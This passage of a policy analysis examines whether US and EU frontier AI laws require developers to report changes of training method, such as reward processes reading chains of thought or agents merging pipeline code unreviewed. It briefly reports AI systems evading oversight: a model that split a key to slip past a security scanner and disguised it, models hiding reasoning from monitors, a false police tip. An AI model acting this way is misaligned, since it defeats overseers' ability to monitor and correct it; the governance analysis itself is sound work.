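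The remaining triggers differ most on Case A, which has already happened. Anthropic reported that it had made errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* explains that one technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward process in about 8% of the model's training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, without anyone noticing. Opus 4.6 also had a separate, much smaller exposure near the end of its training.

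A capability test would probably have missed this, since a model can become harder to monitor without getting better or worse at its tasks. A trigger based on use would also have missed it, because the models' permissions stayed the same. Whether the safety-case trigger required notice depends on how it is read. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring the chain of thought, so on a narrow reading no premise of the argument had failed and no notice was due. But Delaney and colleagues treat a loss of readable reasoning as evidence about means, because a model that can reason unseen is better able to cause harm covertly. On that reading, Anthropic should have reported the error even though its published argument still held.

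Naming a specific method avoids this dispute, provided that the duty covers what the training system does and not just what the company has decided to do. Someone also has to check what the system does. Redwood Research thinks that an audit of 100 random examples of what the grader received would probably have found the larger error. If 8% of examples are affected, the chance of drawing 100 clean ones is about 0.02%. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same audit would miss it at least 99% of the time. A better test for rare errors is to change the chain of thought and nothing else in the episode, then see whether the reward changes. This test can be run automatically on a large scale.

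Even a well-drafted entry would leave a gap. One of the Redwood Research authors guesses that these accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's. He suspects that the models don't distinguish strongly between the space for reasoning and the final answer, so training that rewards a tidy answer also makes the reasoning tidier. A company could then change the reasoning without ever showing the grader the chain of thought, and it would have nothing on the list to report.

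An overseer's concern about a case A notice should depend on what the company finds when it investigates. After OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during RL, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assessed the company's evidence that the effects were small. The reviewer concluded that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the news would otherwise have caused. This supports requiring notice of the method without waiting for proof of harm, because the notice gives outsiders a reason to ask for the evidence.

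In Case B, nothing about the model has to change, so only the triggers based on use and on the safety case can catch it. Delaney and colleagues list the merging of code without human review among the evidence for opportunity, so a company that follows their guide would report it. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could describe the permission to merge as a single new tool, which the guide treats as minor. It could also argue that the agent runs on a model already on public sale and so poses no greater risk than a public system, although the guide's definition of internal use includes released models that have been given expanded access. Both arguments would be hard to sustain under a rule that requires companies to tell the overseer before an agent can change the training pipeline without human approval.

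In case C, the triggers give different results mainly because a "routine" refresh can include important changes. Belfield wants companies to tell governments how much biological sequence data a training set contains, since it may give the model dangerous biological skills. A refresh that added such data would matter even if the rest of the recipe stayed the same. A refresh could also bring in text from an earlier model, and Redwood Research warns that a model that starts from the reasoning of one affected by case A may partly inherit its habit of hiding things. Guan, Wang and colleagues caution in *Monitoring Monitorability* that the ability to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning may be fragile when data sources change. A regulator could deal with this by defining a routine refresh as one that uses the same kinds of sources and the same filters, and by asking the company to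 run a drift test afterwards.

A workable duty would probably combine several triggers. Companies would give notice of planned runs so that the overseer knows when to pay attention. Short lists of training methods and permissions would cover the changes that experts already worry about, and the safety-case trigger would cover those that nobody has foreseen. Graded notice, like that used for medicines and bank models, would let companies save less serious changes for a periodic report.

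### Measuring a shift towards automated research

Listing permissions works for a clear step such as case B, but less well for a gradual change in which agents do a little more of the research each month. To cover such changes, ARI's blueprint proposes regular disclosures about automated AI research, plus a separate filing, with a short deadline, whenever a company discovers a "material shift" between disclosures. ARI singles out automated research partly because it could speed up dangerous advances in every other field, and partly because human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows.

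The main measure would be the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each category of research, which ARI prefers because auditors can check it. Companies could supplement it with their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the agents had done. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code would presumably have been obvious on this measure.

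But a share can also stay the same while the amount of autonomous work grows. If a company devotes 10 of its 100 units of computing power to autonomous work, and a year later devotes 40 of 400, the share is still 10%, but the engineers have perhaps four times as much output to check. Case B might not change the share at all, because the agents could use the same computing power with or without a human reviewer.

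ARI therefore pairs the measure with a test of whether human oversight is meaningful. Each filing would have to report on conditions including:

- whether people can and do intervene in a system's outputs or actions before these become part of wider research work
- whether the volume and speed of the outputs still allow a supervisor to assess each automated action properly
- whether the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe
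- whether the review procedures keep material human control over the system's decisions.

Case B would clearly fail the condition on intervention. The engineer with 72 seconds for each change would probably fail the condition on volume and speed, even though the approval log looked perfect. Companies would also have to report sampling rates, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined, and auditors could compare these rates with the logs.

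The conditions on information and control are much vaguer, and two companies with identical procedures could disagree about whether they meet them. ARI also doesn't say how large a shift must be to count as material, and it leaves the measurement rules to the regulator. One fairly objective solution would be to count a shift as material whenever a company stops meeting any of the four conditions in a category of research where it met them before. The regulator could add a numerical threshold for the share of computing power after seeing a few quarters of data.

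### Objections to these triggers

Many engineers would object that methods change daily, so a company could never finish reporting them. This is a serious problem for a duty to report every change, and Charnock and colleagues' concession about rushed reports shows that a narrower duty doesn't remove it. It matters less if notice is required only when a company first crosses a boundary. A team might edit its reward code fifty times in a day, but it would have to give notice only once, when the grader first received the chain of thought. Similarly, a company that has reported that its agents can merge code without review wouldn't have to report each merge. The rule should therefore cover changes to permissions or the flow of information, and leave individual edits to the company's own logs.

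A list of methods will also go out of date, and it could reveal to rivals which methods matter. Regulators probably can't update a list as fast as researchers invent techniques, which is a good reason to keep the safety-case trigger alongside it. The risk to trade secrets is smaller for widely discussed methods, such as training on the chain of thought, than for obscure ones. If a regulator listed an obscure technique soon after one company had confidentially reported it, competitors could guess that a company was using it. Listing properties instead of named methods would help with both problems. An entry for "training that makes a model's reasoning unreadable to people" covers more techniques than an entry for reasoning in vector space, and it reveals less about who is using which one.

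Abraham and Bucknall complain that existing frameworks rely on phrases such as "material change" and rarely tie them to clear thresholds in behaviour. The developer then decides what is material, much as stock exchanges do under Regulation SCI. Abraham and Bucknall's replacement makes the decision more objective for public models, but someone must still choose the tests and thresholds, which they leave open. The safety-case trigger also relies on judgement, since a company must decide whether its risk has increased. Some judgement is unavoidable, but it can be limited to changes that no specific rule covers. ARI would also reduce the incentive to stay quiet by never penalising a company for a truthful disclosure alone, protecting companies that correct their own errors in good faith, and punishing knowingly false statements.

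Finally, some terms in the debate may be too vague to enforce. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, makes this point about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the methods that produce further improvements. He asks whether the term would cover using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or letting the agent run experiments and choose the best results. He is not sure what a ban would prohibit unless the term is clearly defined.

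Lorica is objecting to proposals to ban or pause such work, and his objection is weaker against a duty to notify. A regulator can require notice when an agent gains the power to change a training pipeline or select experiments, without deciding whether either amounts to recursive self-improvement. Drawing the line too widely also does less harm, because the company has to send an unnecessary notice but can keep working. ARI's measure would still face a version of the same problem. Before anyone could calculate the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work, the regulator would have to decide whether an experiment that an agent designed and a person approved with one click counts as autonomous.

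## What AI laws require when methods change

None of the main frontier AI laws in the United States or the EU clearly requires a developer to report case A (a reward process that can read the chain of thought) or case B (agents that merge changes without human review) when only its own staff use the model. The laws require companies to publish safety policies, describe the models they release, summarise their risk assessments and report serious incidents. An overseer learns about a change of method only if it appears in one of those documents.

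### California

SB 53 has been the template for the other American state laws. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward this total. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting one model's training into several runs.

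Most of the relevant duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and kept its best models for its own research would not owe the state a safety framework or a summary of internal risks. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but revenue is a poor guide to the risks of using models internally, because internal use brings in no sales.

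A large frontier developer must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish any material modification within 30 days, with a justification
- publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies
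- report critical safety incidents.

SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model that only staff use, because it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Even for a public model, the developer has to disclose little about training. The required items include the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company could supply all of this without mentioning what its reward process had access to.

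The 30-day rule covers changes to the framework document, not changes to the practices it describes. Suppose a company promises in its framework that an engineer will approve every change to the training code. If it then wants its agents to merge changes alone, it must rewrite the promise and publish the new version. If it lets the agents do this without revising the framework, it breaks the law, but it publishes no notice that would reveal the breach. If it promised only "appropriate oversight", it can probably make the change without revising the framework.

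The quarterly summary comes closest to a duty to report changes of method. But the company must summarize only "any assessment" it has made, so the content depends on what it chose to assess. It must make some assessment of internal risks, because its framework must describe how it assesses them, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. The framework also determines when and how thoroughly the company does this.

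The interval between summaries adds to the problem. If a company files its summary on 31 January and starts letting agents merge code without review on 2 February, the next summary is due around 30 April, 87 days after the change. Until then, the state would be relying on a description that went out of date two days after it arrived. The next summary needn't discuss code review either if the April assessment doesn't.

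SB 53 doesn't clearly require the company to correct that description. The clause on summaries ends "with written updates, as appropriate", which could mean updates to the risk summary or merely to the filing schedule. A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A January statement that became wrong in February would probably be exempt.

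### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. Its definitions, 30-day rule and internal-use summaries are nearly the same as California's, so it treats cases A and B mostly the same way.

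Some of the differences would help an overseer. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, which leaves less room for vague promises. A company also needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to file its summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set any reasonable schedule itself.

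New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew it every two years, and sooner if there is a "material change" to the information in it. The Act lists that information as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, so a company that handed its training pipeline to AI agents would not have to renew its statement early.

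Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework under it until 2028. For the first year, Illinois will therefore require summaries of any internal-use risk assessments, but not a framework that commits developers to doing those assessments. This may matter little, because the same companies already need a framework for California.

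Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, also from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the rules on frameworks and reports, and describes any material deviations. If a company's framework promised human review, an auditor might well discover case B, although up to a year after it began. Case A would be harder for an auditor to find unless the framework said what the reward process may read.

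### Deadlines for incidents

All these regimes set firm deadlines for reporting incidents, but none for reporting changes of method. The EU figures come from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff.

| Regime | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
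| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | European AI Office |
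| EU Code: death | 10 days | European AI Office |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | European AI Office |

The reporting deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. The Code requires a further report at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final one within 60 days of its resolution. The state laws merely allow a company to amend its first report.

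The state deadlines apply to very few events. A "critical safety incident" means one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
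- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably fits none of these, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The case of the long-running model that split a digital key in two to get it past a security scanner is less clear. The model disguised what it was doing, but OpenAI could have concluded that the episode did not show materially greater catastrophic risk. Cases A and B are not incidents unless something goes badly wrong afterwards.

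One report may eventually satisfy several of these rules. All three states let their regulators accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept a federal regime only if it also required independent audits.

### The European Union

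The safety rules in the EU's AI Act apply to companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁵ operations and deployed it in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. The Code of Practice sets out how these companies can comply. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of its safety chapter, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing in August 2026.

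Meta declined to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, so it has to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act in some other way. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies in this position may get more requests for information, including about modifications to their models throughout the lifecycle. Meta might therefore have to answer more questions about changes in its methods than signatories do, but only when the AI Office asks.

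It is debatable whether the rules cover a model that only staff use, but Kwon and Casper think they usually do. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". A recital, which is an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law, treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system that goes into service. A coding agent with tools and access to company servers seems to be such a system. The Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models shouldn't qualify.

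A company could dispute this reading. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An unreleased model that works on a training pipeline is arguably being used for such activities. The recital may overcome the objection, but it is weaker support than an article of the Act, and Kwon and Casper call key boundaries untested. Their reading also concerns systems deployed inside the EU, so a company whose engineers and agents all work in California could argue that it has deployed nothing in the EU.

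If the rules do apply, they handle case B better than the American laws do. Measure 1.2 of the Code requires a company to evaluate a model again after a large enough change in the computing power used to train or run it, or in its affordances, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its Model Report, a detailed safety document, when the model's capabilities change materially, for example through access to additional tools. An agent that gains the power to change the training pipeline on its own fits these descriptions reasonably well.

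Case A fits these legal triggers badly because the model uses the same computing power and tools as before, and may score the same on every test. The company would have to reassess it only if it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the change had materially undermined its earlier safety justification. As with the safety-case trigger, a company that never claimed to rely on readable reasoning can say that the change did not undermine its justification.

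There may also be no Model Report to update. Kwon and Casper point out that the Code requires one when a company places a model on the market, and that for purely internal systems regulators mainly receive the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its processes. One could reply that if the recital treats an internal model as placed on the market for the purposes of the Act, the model needs a Model Report too. Until the AI Office or a court decides, a company can reasonably argue that it need not report the change.

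### The US federal government

Federal officials have so far relied mostly on requests and voluntary promises. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the White House issued an executive order in June 2026 asking for early access to AI models. Early access lets officials test what a model can do, but it doesn't necessarily reveal how the company trained the model or what its agents may do unsupervised.

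Leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in late September, promising internal controls to track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, cooperation with outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (4 December 2026), the companies have agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. The committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 and will judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord. An auditor could come across case A or B, but none of these promises requires a company to tell the government about it.

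The government has since shifted its focus to incidents. After Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force told developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report breaches and hacks. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Hoefer thinks a shared factual record will make AI harms easier to deal with. However, a record of incidents would leave out changes of method that caused no incident.

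Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, has said it is considering mandatory incident reporting. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, which would be 1 February 2027 if the count began when Trump created the task force on 4 October. MeriTalk also quotes Clayton as wanting a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that keeps the government informed of each step without holding companies back. This is close to the idea behind a notification duty, but he did not propose making the dialogue compulsory.

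Two proposals in Congress would create federal duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and model weights. It would ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a model that never leaves the company. The Great American AI Act, which a Republican and a Democrat published as a discussion draft in June 2026, would require large developers to report critical safety incidents. Incident reporting may have the better prospects after November's elections. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees some signs of supermajorities in Congress for it, although he is less sure of this than of support for stronger export controls.

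### Cases A and B under each regime

The table assumes that the company is a large frontier developer, that only its staff use the model, and that the change causes no incident.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Case A: reward process sees the chain of thought | Case B: agents merge changes without review | When, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | In force, but coverage of internal models is disputed | Only if the company decides that its safety justification has suffered | Probably, if the model has a Model Report | After the company judges the change material, to the AI Office |
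| California SB 53 | In force | Only if a risk assessment covers it | The same, or if the company rewrites its framework | Next summary, up to about three months later, to the Office of Emergency Services; framework changes to the public within 30 days |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Next summary, to the new state office; framework changes as in California |
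| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California | As in California, but the framework rule starts in 2028 | Next summary, to the emergency management agency; framework changes as in California |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | No | — |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Only if officials ask | Only if officials ask | On request, to the Energy Department |
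| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 | No | No | — |

Apart from requests by officials, every "if" in the table depends on a decision by the company. A developer could tell its overseers about case A through the quarterly summaries, but it could usually find a lawful reason not to if it preferred. Overseers are somewhat more likely to be told about case B because frameworks and safety reports are more likely to mention human review, which gives the company something to update.

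The laws also treat the two cases much as they would treat case C, the routine refresh of training data. California would require a transparency report for a refreshed model if it went on sale and the company considered it substantially modified, although an overseer would learn more from one sentence about case A than from that report.

### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the European, Californian, New York and proposed federal rules as they stood in January 2026. They attribute results like these to three gaps, which they call scope ambiguity, static compliance and information asymmetry.

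When a rule's scope is ambiguous, a company can't be sure, or can dispute, whether the rule applies to internal use. California and New York both require a company to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. A single agent that controls a training pipeline might matter more than 10,000 employees who use a chatbot, yet count as less extensive use.

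Static compliance means that the rules are written for a product that changes in distinct releases. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that the company assesses in January and then fine-tunes, connects to new tools and builds into new workflows every day in February. By March it may be substantially different, but if the company judges each step immaterial under its own criteria, it doesn't have to disclose anything in between. SB 53 lets the company set those criteria. The company's framework must describe how it decides that a model is "substantially modified", but no state official has to approve the criteria. The bank rule against splitting a material change into smaller ones would help here, but neither state law has an equivalent.

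Regulators depend on companies to tell them which AI systems exist. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need facts about a company's computing power and models to establish that a law applies, but can't compel the company to disclose those facts until they have established that it does. This seems a little overstated for today's leading developers, since regulators can easily identify companies with more than $500 million in revenue and famous products. It is harder to find out which systems those companies run internally, and New York's disclosure statements won't help because they identify companies, not models.

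A related weakness is that overseers mostly receive summaries. Kwon and Casper stress that neither state law requires companies to share the underlying evaluation data or provides a way to check a company's account. Lawmakers have since started to respond. Illinois will require audits, and California has passed a law on independent bodies that verify AI safety. These measures could make the existing reports more reliable, but if a law doesn't require companies to report on their methods, an auditor checking compliance with it may have no reason to ask about them.

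### The case for California's approach

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the most developed defence of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. They argue that lawmakers face an evidence dilemma. If governments regulate AI too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, serious harm may come first. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. Lawmakers can later use the evidence to write stricter laws.

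One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. The report doesn't claim that SB 53 is sufficient. It calls on California to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

Their argument is a good reason not to prescribe training methods in law. Nobody knows enough yet to say exactly how a company should design its rewards, and a rule written in 2025 might already look mistaken. It is a weaker reason to leave changes of method out of the reports. If the law is meant to gather evidence about what makes AI systems dangerous, officials need to know what companies did as well as how they rated the risk afterwards.

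Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are also more confident than Kwon and Casper about verification. They differ partly because the Carnegie report considers how California could later implement the law, while Kwon and Casper describe what its text provides. Kwon and Casper have the stronger case about the text. The state can punish a false statement, but it receives summaries and would often need outside help to discover that a statement was false.

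### Where a duty could fit

California may soon revise its law. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published an expert panel's recommendations, which would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also wants independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

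Disclosures of computing power would help overseers track a gradual shift towards automated research, but they could miss cases A and B, which can happen without changing the amount used. Testing at every stage has more potential, provided that testers are allowed to examine the training process as well as the finished model.

A separate review of SB 53 is unlikely to help. By 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The terms it must review do not include "extensively" or "substantially modified", which cause most of the difficulty when methods change.

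New York could act without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the new office adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It also requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office". If the office asked companies to describe their reward processes and the permissions of their internal agents, they would have to renew the statement after a material change to either. Companies might object that the legislature meant the statement to identify them, not to describe their research. The Act's examples of additional reports concern incidents, safety plans and frameworks, though the list is expressly incomplete. Even so, these provisions are the closest current American law comes to a duty to report changes of method.

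Congress could close that route. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would stop states from passing their own laws on the development of frontier models, while allowing them to regulate models after deployment. The ban would probably cover state rules about training methods and internal agents. If Congress passed the draft, companies would have to report critical safety incidents to the federal government, but states would lose much of their power to ask beforehand what had changed.

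## How soon notice should be given

If a change of method causes no incident, the closest thing to a deadline in American law is the date of the next quarterly summary. Lawmakers who want earlier notice must decide how many days to allow and which event starts the count. The choice of starting event can move the deadline by months.

The table shows how four possible notice deadlines would apply to case B, in which a company lets its agents merge changes into the training pipeline without human review.

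| Clock | What starts it | What the company would do in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use, with a waiting period | The overseer receives the notice | File, wait perhaps 30 days, then grant the permission |
| At first use | Someone first uses the new method on live work | File on the day the agents get the permission |
| Within days of a change | The change happens, or the company discovers it, or the company decides that it is material | File within the following week |
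| At fixed intervals | The calendar | Include the change in the next quarterly report |

A company can give advance notice of case B because someone has to decide to grant the permission. It can't give advance notice of an accident, such as the error that let Anthropic's reward process read the chain of thought. A duty would therefore need to require notice of accidents once they are discovered, as well as advance notice of deliberate changes so that overseers hear about them in time.

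"First use" also needs a definition. If the notice period began only when staff used a model widely, a company could run a pilot with fifty engineers for months without having to tell overseers. It would be safer to start the period at the first use on a real training run or codebase, however small the team. Amodei's proposed law would time risk assessments in a similar way. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), they would be due when a company starts to train a new frontier model and again when it starts to use the model internally.

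### When a four-day deadline begins

ARI borrowed its deadlines from the reports that American public companies file with the SEC. A company files a 10-Q on its finances each quarter, and an 8-K if something important happens in between. Under ARI's blueprint, developers would file quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research, plus a notice within four business days of a material change.

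However, the blueprint gives two starting points for those four days. Its main text counts from "discovery of a material shift", but its table of filings counts from the change. Suppose a faulty update removes human review from a training pipeline on Monday 1 March 2027, and an engineer notices on Monday 10 May. If the four days start at discovery, the company must file by Friday 14 May. If they start at the change, the deadline was Friday 5 March, 66 days before the engineer noticed.

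The two deadlines are 70 days apart, which is how long the company took to notice. A delay that long would not be unusual, since Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

If the deadline for notice runs from the day a company discovers a change, the company can put it off by not looking. Starting from the day of the change gives the company a reason to look, but one that finds an old error is already late and may be tempted to keep quiet. ARI's blueprint protects truthful disclosures, but it doesn't specify whether that covers a notice that arrives ten weeks late. One compromise would be to count from the day the company discovered the change or the day it would have discovered it by running the checks it had promised, whichever came first.

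CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that the SEC gives public companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident, counted from when they determine that it is material to investors. If the company in the example took two weeks after 10 May to decide that the missing review was material, a similar rule would give it until 28 May. The "reasonable belief" that can start the 72 hours for incidents in New York and Illinois is a better starting point.

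When a change is gradual, it is also hard to say when the company discovered it. A company learns of a shift in ARI's main measure, the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work, only when it calculates that share. If it does so only when preparing its quarterly report, it will discover every shift at the end of the quarter, and the four-day notice will add almost nothing. To get earlier notice, a regulator would have to require more frequent measurements, perhaps weekly, which should take little work if the company already tracks how it uses its computers.

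An outside evaluator can have its own reporting deadline, which doesn't depend on what the company notices. Under a draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress, registered evaluators would regularly review each large developer and report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would help with emergencies but do little for case A or case B, since an evaluator could find either one and reasonably conclude that no disaster was imminent.

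### How much happens between quarterly reports

Reporting at fixed intervals avoids arguments about when a company discovered a change, but it delays notice. If reports cover a 91-day quarter and a change is equally likely on any day, the delay averages 45.5 days and can reach 91. Any time the company takes to prepare the report adds to this. If it takes the full 30 days after the quarter ends that Regulation SCI allows stock exchanges, the average delay rises to 75.5 days and the longest to 121.

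AI models can improve noticeably while overseers wait for notice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimated that the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles roughly every four months (about 122 days). At that rate, a wait of *d* days multiplies that length by 2^(*d*/122).

| Reporting schedule | Average wait | Longest wait | Growth in task length over the average wait | Growth over the longest wait |
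|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 9% | 19% |
| Every 91 days | 45.5 days | 91 days | 30% | 68% |
| Every 91 days, plus 30 days to prepare | 75.5 days | 121 days | 54% | 99% |

On the slowest of these schedules, by the time an overseer learns that a company has changed its agents' permissions, the newest models could handle tasks twice as long as the newest models could when the company made the change.

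These figures are only illustrative, because the trend is uncertain. METR, whose tests are a main source of such estimates, warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, and the leading model had already reached that limit. If task length doubled every eight months, it would grow by 14% over the average wait for a quarterly report and 30% over the longest. The doubling time could also be shorter than four months. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Task length is also an imperfect guide to danger, since a model that works for longer isn't necessarily more inclined to do harm.

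The assumption that changes fall evenly across the quarter also favors quarterly reporting, because a company that wanted to delay scrutiny could make its most sensitive changes just after each report. Those changes would then go unreported for about 91 days.

Charnock and colleagues propose that a company report whenever it significantly changes its use of internal models, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. In their view, a fixed schedule is simpler to enforce and easier to verify, while reports prompted by changes are more informative but put more strain on staff and rely on the company to monitor itself. They don't discuss another advantage of combining the two, which is that a change the company wrongly considers insignificant should still appear in a report within 90 days, provided that the report has to describe current practice in full.

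The phrase "whichever is sooner" leaves unclear whether a special notice restarts the 90-day count. If a company reports a single change on day 60 and the count restarts, the overseer might not learn about a smaller change made on day 5 until day 150. A special notice should therefore not restart the count unless it covers everything that a regular report would.

### Proposals for a waiting period

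In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body, backed by the US government, that would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release", as TechCentral quotes him, and passing the tests could later become a condition of selling in the United States. An executive order of June 2026 had already told officials to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

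Both proposals count back from public release, which is too late to cover internal use. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, so a 30-day review would have started after about five months of that use. A model that was never released would get no review.

Amodei's speed limit starts much earlier. His essay of 30 November 2026 suggested that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of the next. Mynavi News reports that the wait would apply to models with a large gain in capability, and that the responsible agency could extend it. Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait, which starts when training ends, according to the announcement quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

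Counting the waiting period from the end of training would work poorly in a law that relied on notice. If a company finished training on 1 June but told the overseer on 20 July, the overseer would have only 11 days of a 60-day wait left to examine the model. The FDA's 30 days begin when the agency receives the notice, so late notice delays the company without shortening the agency's review. An AI rule could also start the count on receipt, and pause it if the notice left out something essential.

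Even 90 days may be too short for an unfamiliar method. The surveillance court needed five months to rule on the NSA's bundled messages. Letting an agency extend the wait would help, but it would also worry companies. De Mooy argues that a governance process differs from government discretion partly because its timelines are bounded, and she cites the nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models in 2026 under an export control order. Limiting the length of an extension and requiring written reasons for it would address much of her concern.

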